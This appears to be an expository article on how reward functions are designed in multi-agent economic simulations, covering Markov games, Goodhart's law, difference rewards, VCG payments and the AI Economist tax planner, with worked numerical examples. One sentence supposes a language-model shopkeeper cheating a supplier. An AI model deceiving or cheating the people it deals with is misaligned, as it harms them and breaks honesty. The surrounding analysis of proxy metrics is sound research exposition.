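# Reward functions in multi-agent economic simulations and the risk of optimising proxy market metrics

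## How simulated markets reward their agents

A multi-agent economic simulation is a computer model of a market or a whole economy in which programs called agents act as the participants, such as households that work and shop, firms that hire and set prices, traders, and sometimes a central bank or tax authority. At each step, every agent observes part of the economy and acts, and the model then computes the results, such as which goods were traded, at what price, and how much money each agent has left. Economists have built such models for decades, mostly with agents that follow rules written by the modeller. In more recent models, the agents learn how to act. The modeller supplies a reward, a number the agent receives after each step, and the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that make its total reward as large as it can.

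A modeller can write rules that determine what a simulated firm does, or choose a reward and let the firm learn whatever behaviour scores well. The reward is usually based on a quantity that is easy to compute, such as profit, sales or total output, while the purpose of the simulation may be harder to measure, such as how well a market serves its buyers. The agents optimise the reward even when it conflicts with that purpose.

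### A seller that learns

Suppose a seller makes a good at a cost of 2 per unit and has to choose a price p, at which buyers take 10 − p units. One way to program this seller is with a fixed rule of charging three times cost. *ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024), which describes an economic simulator from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, calls this kind of strategy "rule-based", meaning that its output is a pre-defined function of its inputs.

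A learning seller starts without such a function. It tries a price of 3 and earns a profit of 7, tries 8 and earns 12, tries 5 and earns 15, and shifts towards the most profitable prices until it settles near 6, where profit peaks at 16. The rule-based seller also charges 6, so an observer could not tell the two apart until conditions change. If cost rises to 4, the rule sets a price of 12, at which nobody buys, while the learner moves up gradually to 7. If cost returns to 2 and the modeller switches the reward from profit to revenue, the learner moves down to 5, where revenue is highest, while the rule-based seller still charges 6 because it never had a reward.

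Computer scientists call this trial-and-error method reinforcement learning, or multi-agent reinforcement learning when several agents learn in a shared environment and each one's reward depends on what the others do.

### The stochastic game

The usual mathematical frame for such a setting is the stochastic game, or Markov game. Its parts are these:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a state s, which describes the whole economy at one moment, with every price, every stock of goods and every bank balance;
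- for each agent i, an observation oᵢ, the part of the state that this agent sees (a firm in ABIDES-Economist observes its own stock, wage, price and sales, for example, but never its customers' savings);
- for each agent i, an action aᵢ, which for the firm is the price and the wage that take effect at the next step;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the actions of all the agents together;
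- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

Each agent has its own reward function, but its reward depends on the actions of all the agents. A seller's profit, for example, depends on its competitors' prices as well as its own.

In ABIDES-Economist the firm's reward at each step is

price × units sold − wage × labour hired − χ × price × unsold stock.

The first two terms together give the firm's profit. The modellers added the third, a penalty for the risk of holding inventory, and the weight χ (chi) sets its size. A firm that sells 4 units at a price of 6, pays 8 in wages and has 2 units left over makes a profit of 16, but with χ at 0.1 its reward is 14.8. The difference of 1.2 results from a modelling decision.

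The agent's objective is also larger than the next reward. It maximises its expected return, the sum of its rewards up to some horizon H, with later rewards counting for less:

Rᵢ(0) + β·Rᵢ(1) + β²·Rᵢ(2) + … + β^(H−1)·Rᵢ(H−1).

The discount factor β lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between agents. An agent with a β near 0 values little beyond the current step's reward, while one with a β near 1 values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

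Suppose now that a second, identical seller opens, that both can charge either 5 or 6, and that buyers all go to the cheaper shop and split evenly when the prices match. If both charge 6, each earns 8 per round. If one drops to 5, it takes the whole market and earns 15 while the other earns nothing. If both charge 5, each earns 7.5. A seller that considers only the next reward should undercut. But suppose the rival responds by charging 5 in every later round, and the game has no end date. Undercutting then earns 15 once and 7.5 in each later round, while holding the price at 6 earns 8 every round. With β at 0.9, the return is 82.5 from undercutting and 80 from holding. With β at 0.95, it is 157.5 from undercutting and 160 from holding. Raising β therefore makes holding the better action, even though the rewards and the rival's behaviour are unchanged.

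### Equilibrium, and whether learners reach it

Economists usually describe the resting point of such a game as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In a single round between the two sellers, both charging 5 is an equilibrium, because a seller that raised its price to 6 would lose all its customers. Both charging 6 is not an equilibrium, because each seller could nearly double its profit by undercutting the other. Yet both sellers would be better off at 6 than at 5. Whether an outcome is an equilibrium depends on the agents' incentives under the given rewards, so an equilibrium can still be bad for the sellers, the buyers or the person who built the simulation.

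Learning agents do not necessarily reach an equilibrium. In the simplest training scheme, all agents learn at once and each treats the others as part of its environment, so the best strategy for each agent keeps changing as the others learn. Researchers can rarely work out the equilibrium on paper either, because a strategy in these games maps every possible observation to an action, and there are infinitely many such maps.

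Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024), in *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*, tried to avoid this problem with an algorithm called Policy Space Response Oracles. It keeps a small collection of strategies for each agent and uses simulation runs to estimate what each agent earns under the possible combinations. It finds an equilibrium of that reduced game, then trains one agent to respond as well as it can while the others keep to their equilibrium strategies. It adds the new strategy to the collection and repeats. In an economy of households, firms, a central bank and a government, the resulting strategies had lower total regret than those from simultaneous learning, where regret is what an agent could gain by switching on its own to the alternative strategy. Behaviour also differed, with households working longer hours at the firms where they had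 more skill. This is some reason for caution about any single training run, because behaviour that seems to follow from the reward may partly be a product of the training scheme.

### Where the reward comes from

The most common reward is the agent's own profit or, for a household, its own utility, which is a formula the designer chooses for how well off the household is. ABIDES-Economist adds up, over all firms, a term for goods consumed from that firm, a term for savings, and a penalty of ν times the square of the hours worked there. The consumption term flattens out as consumption grows, which is standard and plausible. The labour penalty is odder because it depends on how the hours are divided among firms. Eight hours at one firm give a penalty of 64ν, while four hours at each of two firms give only 32ν. A household that learns to split its week between two employers may therefore be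 responding only to the squared term, and not to anything about labour markets, though the formula could be defended on the grounds that variety perhaps makes work less tiring.

A modeller can instead give every agent the same reward, a total over the whole group. If each of the two sellers receives their joint profit, undercutting lowers each seller's reward from 16 to 15, so the pair behaves like one monopolist. Shared rewards suit teams, but in a market of a hundred sellers the total also changes with the actions of the other ninety-nine, so each seller learns slowly. Difference rewards are designed to fix this by giving each agent the total minus what the total would have been without that agent.

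Planners are agents that set rules for the others, such as tax rates. A planner's reward is normally a social welfare function, a formula that combines the situations of everyone in the population into one number. The government in ABIDES-Economist receives a weighted sum of household utilities, and choosing the weights is a political judgement about how much each household counts. If every household has a weight of 1, the formula is utilitarian. If the household with the least savings has a weight of 1 and all the others have 0, economists call it Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. If a light tax leaves a rich and a poor household with utilities of 10 and 2, and a heavier one leaves them with 7 and 4, the utilitarian total is higher under the light tax (12 against 11) and the Rawlsian figure is higher under the heavier one (4 against 2). Dwarakanath and colleagues chose weights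 between these two extremes, which decrease with savings and increase with debt, within a minimum and a maximum.

In the reward for their central bank, a weight that looks like a technical detail can determine which goal takes priority. The reward is minus the squared distance between inflation and its target, plus λ times the square of total production. The inflation part can never rise above zero, while the production part has no upper limit. If λ is 0.001 and production is 10 units, raising production to 11 adds 0.021 to the reward, slightly more than missing the inflation target by 14 percentage points subtracts. These numbers are illustrative, but a modeller who wanted to put stable prices ahead of output would have to choose λ with the units of production in mind. Otherwise, the trained central bank would tolerate inflation.

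In simulations where language models run the shops, the operator states the goal in the prompt, the text the model reads before it acts. An instruction to run a shop and make as much money as possible is not a training reward. The model may check its bank balance every morning and change its strategy, but its weights, the internal values set by training, stay the same throughout the run. The operator may compute a score from the final balance, but the model is not trained on that score. If the model cheats a supplier, the explanation must therefore lie in its earlier training and in how it interpreted the prompt. Some experiments do use a language model's results in a simulated market to update its weights, and in those experiments the results serve as a training reward.

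### What the simulation is for

How good a reward is depends on the simulation's purpose. If the aim is to reproduce a real market, the reward is a hypothesis about people, and the test is whether the simulated market behaves like the real one. Dwarakanath and colleagues point to known regularities as a check, such as the law of demand, by which people buy less of a good when its price rises. They also took wages and preferences from US data and the economic literature, since no public data set tracks individual agents. Their own two scenarios (households with different skills choosing where to work, and a production boost at one of two firms) passed a looser test, in that the behaviour matched what one would intuitively expect, but this is weak support because intuition also guided the choice of rewards.

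A second purpose is policy design, which needs two kinds of reward in the same model. The simulated citizens' rewards are still hypotheses about people, but the planner's reward specifies what the designer wants, so no data can show it to be right.

The third purpose is to train or test agents that will later act outside the simulation, in real shops or on real exchanges. Here the reward is in effect an instruction. Suppose the two sellers learn to hold their prices at 6. For an economist studying whether real sellers could drift into high prices without communicating, this is a finding, and profit was the right reward because real sellers pursue it. For a company that wanted a pricing agent it could lawfully and decently use with customers, the same code and reward have produced a defective product. Much of the disagreement over whether a simulated agent "misbehaved" comes from this difference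 in purpose, so it helps to identify which purpose an experiment served.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists had trouble with measurable targets well before anyone trained agents in simulated markets. In 1970 the Bank of England published estimates in which the amount of money that people and firms wished to hold moved in a stable way with incomes and interest rates. If the relation was reliable, the authorities could slow the growth of money by raising interest rates alone, without direct limits on bank lending. They dropped the limits in 1971. Charles Goodhart, who had worked on the estimates, described the experience that followed as troublesome and at times unhappy in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984).

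Broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equations implied. Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, calls the equations "spectacularly wrong". Critics blamed lax policy for the growth. Goodhart attributed much of it to the new regime, under which banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could take out a loan and deposit the money, arguably at a profit. Each such deposit increased the measured money supply without anyone buying anything.

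Goodhart was intrigued by a pattern across countries. Such equations broke down in most developed economies in those years, but the worst breakdown was nearly always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He turned this into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. The usual wording, given in LSE's biography of him (LSE, 2024), is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when pressure is placed on it for control purposes. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its most popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

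In a later British episode the reverse happened, and the government met its goal even though the metric failed. From 1980 the Thatcher government made a target for broad money the centrepiece of its economic strategy. Banks had by then moved business out of the measured total to escape a limit on the growth of deposits. When the limit ended that summer, the business came back, and the measure jumped by nearly 5 per cent in a month, more than double the Bank of England's forecast. It kept growing fast for years, but inflation, which was what the government cared about, fell about as fast as it had hoped. Goodhart (2007), in *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, nevertheless argued that central banks had gone too far in ignoring measures of money, which remained useful as a cross-check.

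Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) made a more systematic argument, now called the Lucas critique. The large forecasting models of the time computed the next period's economy from the present one, government policy, random shocks and a list of parameters θ, such as the share of an extra pound of income that people spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, then compared two policies by changing the policy and leaving θ fixed. But θ summarises decisions that people made under the old policy, and sensible people decide differently under a new one. θ therefore changes with policy, and the comparison is invalid however well the model has forecast in the past.

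One of his examples concerns inflation. Suppose firms produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than they expected:

extra output = k × (inflation − expected inflation).

If inflation stays around 2 per cent, firms expect 2 per cent, and output is high in the years when inflation happens to reach 4. The data therefore show a dependable trade-off. But if a government relies on this trade-off and aims for 4 per cent every year, firms come to expect 4 per cent, and inflation rises without any extra output.

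Simulations with learning agents partly answer the Lucas critique. Dwarakanath and colleagues cite this critique against models in which only one agent learns. One example in their survey is a 2021 study by Hinterlang and Tänzer, in which a central bank learned to set interest rates in an economy modelled by a neural network fitted to historical US data. The bank met its targets better than common interest-rate rules did, but the simulated public could respond only as the public had in the past. When households and firms also learn, they adjust to each new policy, but they still pursue rewards that the modeller wrote and that stay the same under every policy, so a mistake in those rewards affects every response.

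### Proxy and goal

The intended goal is the outcome that the designer of a simulation wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that the agents optimise in its place. In the earlier example of a seller who is alone in the market, with a cost of 2 per unit, the designer might want trade to benefit people as much as possible. Economists measure this by the gains from trade, which are what the goods are worth to their buyers minus what they cost to make. In a real market the designer cannot see what a good is worth to each buyer, but can easily count units sold. At every price the designer has observed, say between 3 and 9, more units went with larger gains, so the designer makes units sold the reward.

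| Price | Units sold | Profit | Gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| 0 | 10 | −20 | 30 |

As the learner cuts its price to 2, the designer's goal improves along with the metric. Below 2 the reward keeps rising, so the learner keeps cutting until it gives the good away. The last two units then go to people who value them at less than they cost to make, and the seller loses 20 per round. The old regularity was real, but it held over the range of prices that sellers had chosen for other reasons, and the reward pushed the seller out of that range.

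Profit, the more obvious reward, serves the designer's goal less well in this market. A lone seller settles on a price of 6, where the gains from trade are only 24. If a second seller also learns from profit and both can charge any price, short-sighted undercutting drives the price down towards 2 and raises the gains towards 32. If both sellers are patient enough to hold the price at 6, the gains are 24 again. How well profit works as a proxy therefore depends on which other agents are in the market and what they have learned, which a designer cannot discover by testing the reward on one agent alone.

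## A crowded marketplace: turning a total into a reward for each agent

A designer who cares about a whole market can often measure a total, such as the sellers' combined income, but the agents learn separately and each needs its own reward. In computer science, the credit assignment problem is the task of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. Game theorists mostly take the players' payoffs as given and study what the players will do. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) describes the designer as facing the inverse problem of choosing payoffs that will produce a desired outcome.

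### The El Farol bar

The standard test case comes from the economist Brian Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to a bar, modelled on El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them come, and they know only how many came in past weeks. A forecast that everyone shares will be wrong. If all 100 expect a quiet night, for example, all 100 go.

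Arthur gave each simulated person several crude rules for forecasting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person acted on whichever rule had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60 in all his experiments, although the rules in use kept changing.

Arthur was studying how people reason when no correct model is available, and nobody in his simulation was trying to maximise the whole group's enjoyment. Wolpert and Tumer looked at the bar in terms of that total. It is highest when the bar is exactly at capacity every week, which an average attendance of 60 does not guarantee. Attendance could alternate between 75, when everyone present has a bad evening, and 45, when people at home miss a good one.

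### Eight sellers and three rewards

In a smaller example, eight sellers each choose between a marketplace and an outside job that pays 2. Each of the n sellers who enter the marketplace earns 10 − n, because every extra stall takes trade from the others. The designer wants to maximise total income, which is n(10 − n) + 2(8 − n), or 16 + 8n − n². This total peaks at 32, when four sellers enter the marketplace and four take the outside job.

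Suppose each seller's reward is its own payoff. If four sellers are already in the marketplace, a fifth would earn 5 by entering and 2 by staying out, so it enters. Its entry lowers each of the other four sellers' payoffs by 1, but its own reward doesn't include that loss. A sixth and a seventh enter for the same reason. The eighth would earn 2 either way, so the marketplace ends up with either seven sellers and a total payoff of 23, or eight sellers and a total of 16, which is no more than they would earn if the marketplace did not exist.

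Giving every seller the total as its reward removes this conflict, since a fifth entrant would now cut its own reward from 32 to 31. But it makes learning harder. Suppose three sellers are inside, and a fourth tries entering in the same round that two of the three leave. The total, and so the newcomer's reward, falls from 31 to 28. This makes the newcomer less inclined to enter, although the total would have fallen to 23 if it had stayed out. Eight sellers can average out such coincidences with enough repetition, but hundreds would need far longer.

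The difference reward gives each seller only what its presence adds to the total, holding the other sellers' actions fixed. An entrant receives 11 − 2n, which is its own income of 10 − n minus the 1 by which it lowers the income of each of the n − 1 other entrants. A seller that stays out receives 2. A fourth entrant receives 3, so it does better by entering, while a fifth would receive 1 and stays out. Four sellers therefore enter, and the total reaches 32. The unlucky newcomer, who entered as two others left, now receives 7, compared with 2 for staying out.

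| Entrants | Own payoff inside | Difference reward inside | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 28 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 31 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 31 |
| 7 | 3 | −3 | 23 |
| 8 | 2 | −5 | 16 |

The subtracted term does not depend on what the seller does, so when a seller changes its action and its difference reward rises, the total rises by the same amount. The subtraction also cancels every part of the total that the seller cannot affect.

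### The experiment with seven nights

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, compared the three rewards on an enlarged bar problem. Each week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to attend. A night with x visitors produces a reward of α·x·e^(−x/6), which rises until six people attend and then falls. In one version of the experiment, the weight α is 1 for every night, and in another it is 7 for a single night and 0 for the rest. Six visitors on each of seven nights would make 42, so there are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold, and none can stay home.

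Each agent keeps an estimate of what each night is worth to it. After a visit, it moves its estimate for that night towards the reward it received. It tends to choose nights with high estimates, with some randomness that fades over time. The researchers used the same learning settings for all three rewards and averaged the results over 50 runs.

When agents received an equal share of their own night's reward, the total was poor and got worse with time. In a typical run with equal nights, they had spread themselves evenly by week 2,000, about 24 to a night, for a total of 3.25. This is the overcrowded marketplace again, since anyone on a fuller night gains by moving to an emptier one until all seven are equally bad. With the shared total as the reward, the total at week 2,000 was 6.01, and the agents took 6,500 weeks to reach the optimum. With the difference reward, the total at week 2,000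 was already the optimal 13.05, which the agents had reached in less than a thirtieth of the time. When only one night counted, agents rewarded with the shared total took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as with the difference reward.

Wolpert and colleagues also estimated how strongly each reward responds to an agent's own choice relative to everyone else's choices, and found that this ratio was about 11 times higher for the difference reward than for the total. In the version with one valuable night, adding more agents made the shared total steadily harder to learn from but hardly affected the difference reward. The difference reward also takes less information to compute here, because the other six nights cancel out of the subtraction and leave only the attendance on the agent's own night.

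Rewards that add up to the total don't necessarily lead agents to increase it. In both the marketplace and the bar, the agents' own payoffs add up exactly to the total, yet the agents still produce a poor total. Wolpert and colleagues identified the condition that rewards need to meet, which is that when one agent changes its behaviour and nothing else changes, its reward and the total must move in the same direction. The bar is an easy test of this condition, because the formula for the total is known and one agent's choice has only small effects on the others. Their result is therefore strong evidence about the mechanism but weaker evidence about complicated economies.

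### What the total leaves out

With equal nights, the agents found an optimum in which six attend on each of six nights and the other 132 all attend on the seventh. An agent that moved from the packed night to one of the good ones would lower the total by about 0.03, while its presence on the packed night makes practically no difference, so under the difference reward it stays. If visitors share a night's reward equally, 36 agents do well and 132 get almost nothing, whereas under the own-payoff reward everyone got the same small amount. A designer might object to this inequality, but the total doesn't measure how enjoyment is distributed, so the difference reward, which is calculated from the total, doesn't either.

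The marketplace has the same weakness when entry causes harm that the designer does not measure. Suppose each entrant causes a harm of 3, such as noise for the neighbours. The true total is then 16 + 5n − n², which peaks at 22 with two or three entrants. The sellers' rewards still come from measured income, so four enter and the true total is 20. If the designer subtracts the harm from the total before computing the differences, an entrant's reward becomes 8 − 2n and only two or three enter.

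A loss of 2 is modest. Under the own-payoff reward, with seven or eight entrants, the true total would be 2 or −8, so solving the credit assignment problem helped a great deal even with an incomplete metric. But solving it can do harm if the metric omits a benefit. If each entrant brings shoppers extra choice worth 4, the true total is 16 + 12n − n², which is 48 with the four entrants that the difference reward produces and 51 with the seven that can enter under the own-payoff reward. The extra entrants partly make up for the benefit missing from the metric. A difference reward aligns each agent with the measured total, whether or not the designer measured the right thing.

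### Taxes and auction payments

Economists call the correction for crowding a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the costs they impose on others. With four sellers, each one lowers the earnings of the other three by 1 apiece. A tax of 3 leaves an entrant with 6 − 3 = 3, which is also its difference reward. A market organiser could get the same result with a flat entry fee, since any fee between 3 and 4 leads exactly four sellers to enter. *LOPT* (2023) applies Pigou's idea to multi-agent reinforcement learning. A central agent learns a tax or allowance for each other agent and adds it to that agent's reward, so that the reward includes the agent's effect on the others.

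An organiser in a real market usually has to ask people what things are worth to them, and they may lie. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, named after three economists, deal with this. Everyone reports their values, the organiser picks the option with the highest reported total, and each participant i pays

(the best total the others could have had without i) − (the total the others get with i).

Participant i's own value minus this payment equals the total with i minus the best total without i. Participants can gain only by raising the true total, so honest reports serve them best. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the second-price auction as a special case. If an item is worth 10 to one bidder and 7 to another, the first wins, pays 7 and gains 3, the amount that bidder's presence added to the total.

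The resemblance is close enough that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a dictionary between game theory and reinforcement learning, pairs these payments with the counterfactual baseline, the quantity a learning algorithm subtracts to isolate one agent's contribution. The two calculations differ in what the other agents do once one is removed. Under the difference reward, if one of the four entrants disappears, the other three stay inside for a total of 29, so the entrant is credited with 3. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves organiser would send in a replacement from outside, for a total of 30, so the entrant keeps only 2. Both calculations give the entrant the right incentive because it can't control the amount subtracted. Both also omit the effect of noise on the neighbours unless someone asks them about it.

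### Computing the world without the agent

The subtracted term describes a counterfactual, a situation that never happened, so it has to be computed or estimated. This takes one line of algebra in the marketplace, but Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments require a new optimisation for every participant. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026), which models a market where electricity users trade cuts in supply, uses these payments only as a benchmark because they require N + 1 optimisations for N participants and may leave a deficit.

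Researchers can measure an agent's effect on the others by rerunning a simulation without it. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) does this for self-driving cars choosing routes, removing each car in turn and measuring how the travel times of the others change. In a simulation of the Saint-Arnoult road network, including this effect in the reward shortened travel times for half of the self-driving cars and for the system as a whole. The designer still has to decide whose delays count, and the experiments include one version that counts only delays to other self-driving cars and one that counts delays to all traffic. A later paper, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026), counts travel time for all vehicles, so the self-driving cars' rewards include the delays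 they cause human drivers.

Chance events complicate the comparison. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) simulated eight firefighting units working on a randomly spreading fire. To compute a unit's difference reward, the simulator replays one step without that unit's intervention but with the same random draws. When the steps with and without the intervention used different draws, the variance of the reward was 934 times larger, and nearly half of the computed contributions were negative, even though fighting the fire can never increase burning in this simulator.

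With the same learning algorithm and eight training runs per reward, the burn score (a measure of how long the map burned, where lower is better) was 26.6 per cent for the shared reward, 24.7 per cent for a simple proxy that rewarded units for treating cells on or next to the fire, and 20.9 per cent for the difference reward. The proxy did better than the shared reward, but it also rewarded units for duplicating each other's work and for treatments that saved nothing. The difference reward covers only a single step, so it gives no credit for the spread that a firebreak cut well ahead of the flames later prevents.

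Many simulators cannot be restored to an earlier moment, so a popular alternative is to learn the counterfactual from experience. The COMA method trains a neural network, the critic, to predict the team's return for each action an agent might take. It then credits the agent with the prediction for its actual action minus the average prediction across all its possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each. With this average, the designer does not need to choose a default action to represent the agent's absence, a choice that Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, describe as potentially problematic.

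In the wildfire simulation, a COMA-style critic scored 27.0 per cent, no better than the shared reward. Half of the agents trained this way had stopped learning because of a technical limit on their outputs, but removing the limit did not improve the result. Moghaddasi checked four of the critics against replays. Their predictions explained over 90 per cent of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. Credit is a small difference between two large predictions, so modest errors in the predictions can exceed it. The finding comes from one simulator and one family of critics, but it is a good reason not to treat accurate predictions of a total as evidence that each agent's share is right.

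Researchers now apply the same subtraction to teams of language models. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare the score of a joint answer with the score after removing one model's contribution, and train each model on the difference its contribution makes. This difference is harder to interpret than in a marketplace. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several models each describe one region of a scan, and another model combines their descriptions into a report. When the researchers delete one description, the combining model receives an input unlike those it normally gets, so the drop in score depends both on how useful the description was and on how well the combining model handles its absence.

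## Tax planners rewarded for equality, output, welfare or votes

A difference reward changes what each agent receives, so that agents raise a total by pursuing their own rewards. A tax planner instead changes the rules, setting tax rates to maximise a social welfare function while the simulated workers pursue their own money and leisure. The designer therefore has to express an idea of a good society as a formula.

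The founding system came from the research group at the software company Salesforce. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained simulated workers and a planner together. They published a revised version under the same main title in *Science Advances* (2022).

### Gathering, trading and building

The workers live on a square grid, 25 by 25 cells for four workers and 40 by 40 for ten. Wood and stone appear at random on certain cells, and a worker collects them by moving there. Building a house takes one unit of each and earns the worker between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Workers can also sell wood and stone to each other for up to 10 coins a unit.

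A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal rate, the rate on each extra coin earned, for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, the simulator collects the tax and shares it equally among the workers. The planner observes market prices and everyone's coins, stocks and incomes, but not their skill. A real tax authority can't observe skill either, so it can tax people's actual earnings but not their potential earnings.

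A worker's utility is

(C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L,

where C is its coins, L is all the labour it has done so far, and η (eta) sets how quickly extra coins lose value. Its reward at each step is the change in this utility. In a preprint from between the two versions, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) list the settings. η is 0.23, a move or a gathered unit costs 0.21 of labour, a trade costs 0.05, and building a house costs 2.1.

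A worker with the lowest skill, 100 coins and the materials for a house earns 10 coins by building it. Those coins add about 3.4 in utility, and subtracting the labour leaves a reward of 1.3. A builder with the highest skill earns 30 coins and a reward of about 8. If the low-skill worker already had 1,000 coins, another 10 would add only about 2.0 in utility, which would no longer outweigh the labour. A high tax also removes the incentive to build. At a marginal rate of 60 per cent, the low-skill worker with 100 coins ends the year with 5.5 of the 10 coins it earned, including the quarter of its own tax that it gets back in a four-worker world, and its reward for building falls to about −0.2.

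The planner's reward is the change in a social welfare function from one step to the next. Without discounting, the rewards over a run would add up to the final level of welfare. The discount factor of 0.998 is close to 1, but over 1,000 steps it reduces a gain to about 14 per cent of its value, which gives the planner a reason to bring improvements forward.

### What equality times productivity counts

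The main welfare function is a product of two measures. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that compares the gaps between people with the total:

gini = (sum of |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × total coins)

equality = 1 − N/(N − 1) × gini.

Equality is 1 when all workers have the same number of coins and 0 when one worker has all the coins.

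| Coins | Total | Gini | Equality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30, 210 | 300 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 120 |
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 160 | 0 | 1 | 160 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 120 | 0 | 1 | 120 |

A planner with this reward prefers the second population to the first, although the total is little more than half as large and the richest worker has lost 170 coins so that the others could gain 10 each. It is indifferent between the first population and the third, in which the rich worker's extra 180 coins simply do not exist. Multiplying out the formula shows why. With four workers ranked by wealth, the product equals

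2 × poorest + 4/3 × second poorest + 2/3 × second richest + 0 × richest.

Another coin for the richest worker raises the total and lowers equality, and the two effects cancel exactly. With ten workers the weights also run from 2 down to 0, in smaller steps. The richest worker's income can still raise the planner's reward, but only if it is taxed and redistributed. Some people hold values like these, and a designer could defend them. However, Zheng and colleagues describe the product as a balance between equality and productivity, and a reader would probably not expect that to give one worker in four a weight of zero.

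The product measures money but not effort. If each worker in the second population did 10 units of labour for its 40 coins, its utility would be about 10.9. If it did 30 units for the same coins, its utility would be about −9.1, well below the −1.3 of a worker that stood still for the whole run. The product is 160 in both cases. The workers would avoid doing that much labour for 40 coins, because their own rewards fall as they work more, and this limits the damage. Within that limit, the planner has no reason to prefer a tax that leaves workers more rest.

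Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a second welfare function, a weighted average of the workers' utilities in which each worker's weight is inversely proportional to their coins. They call it utilitarian, though the weights are far from equal. Between workers with 10 and 40 coins, the poorer one has a weight of 0.8 and the richer one 0.2. Because this function is built from utilities, it does count effort, but the changing weights mean that welfare can fall when one worker gains coins and nobody loses anything. If two idle workers have 10 and 160 coins, welfare is 9.70. If the richer one's coins double to 320, welfare falls to 9.46, because that worker's weight shrinks by a larger factor than their utility grows.

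Any composite score, including Agent Bazaar's market-health scores, needs the same kind of check, because the weights are often hidden until someone multiplies out the formula.

### Training two levels at once

The planner and the workers learn at the same time, so each side's best strategy keeps changing. Early in training, workers can learn to stand still, because an untrained worker wanders about, using labour on every move and earning almost nothing. High random taxes make this more likely, since even a worker that happens to build a house keeps little of the payment.

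Zheng and colleagues dealt with this through three curricula, or training schedules that gradually make a problem harder. In an opening phase without taxes, they slowly raised the cost of labour to its full value. (This phase lasted 50 million steps according to the text of the 2021 preprint, but 25 million according to its table of settings.) In the main phase of a billion steps, they capped tax rates at 10 per cent and gradually lifted the cap over 27 million steps. They also gave the planner a bonus for choosing rates at random, which faded over 50 million steps. The workers therefore trained under a wide range of tax schedules before the planner began to optimise them.

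The last curriculum was necessary. When the bonus faded too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because the workers' clumsy behaviour distorted its reward. A planner's reward measures how a tax affects workers at that point in training, so a tax may score badly only because the workers have not yet learned how to respond to it.

### Gains over the Saez formula

The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the marginal tax rate at income z as

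(1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e).

G is the average weight society puts on people earning more than z, with 1 as the average for everyone. The number a describes how quickly incomes become rarer above z. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1 per cent more of each extra coin. If people respond strongly to taxes, e is high and the best rate is low. With invented values of 0.4 for G and 2 for a, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 26 per cent and an elasticity of 3 gives 9 per cent.

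In a simple economy where 100 workers each choose their hours once and never trade, the trained planner arrived at almost the same taxes and welfare as the formula. This is a useful check because the right answer for that economy is known from theory. That isn't true of the grid world, where a standard regression of income on tax rates gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but welfare was highest at about 3 when Zheng and colleagues tried a range of values in the formula.

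They attribute much of the gap to trade. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income. In the grid world, a higher rate in the second-highest bracket made the most skilled builder buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although their own incomes never came near that bracket.

Even with the better value of 3 in the Saez formula, the trained planner raised equality times productivity by more than 12 per cent over the Saez taxes with four workers, and by 8.6 per cent with ten. Planners trained on the inverse-income average raised it by more than 8 and 2 per cent respectively. The 2020 version had reported a 16 per cent gain in equality times productivity. Zheng and colleagues also compared the planner with a simplified version of US federal income tax and with a market without taxes, which always had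 the highest productivity and the lowest equality. The trained planner scored highest throughout, and every difference was statistically significant except the one with the US taxes in one of six worlds.

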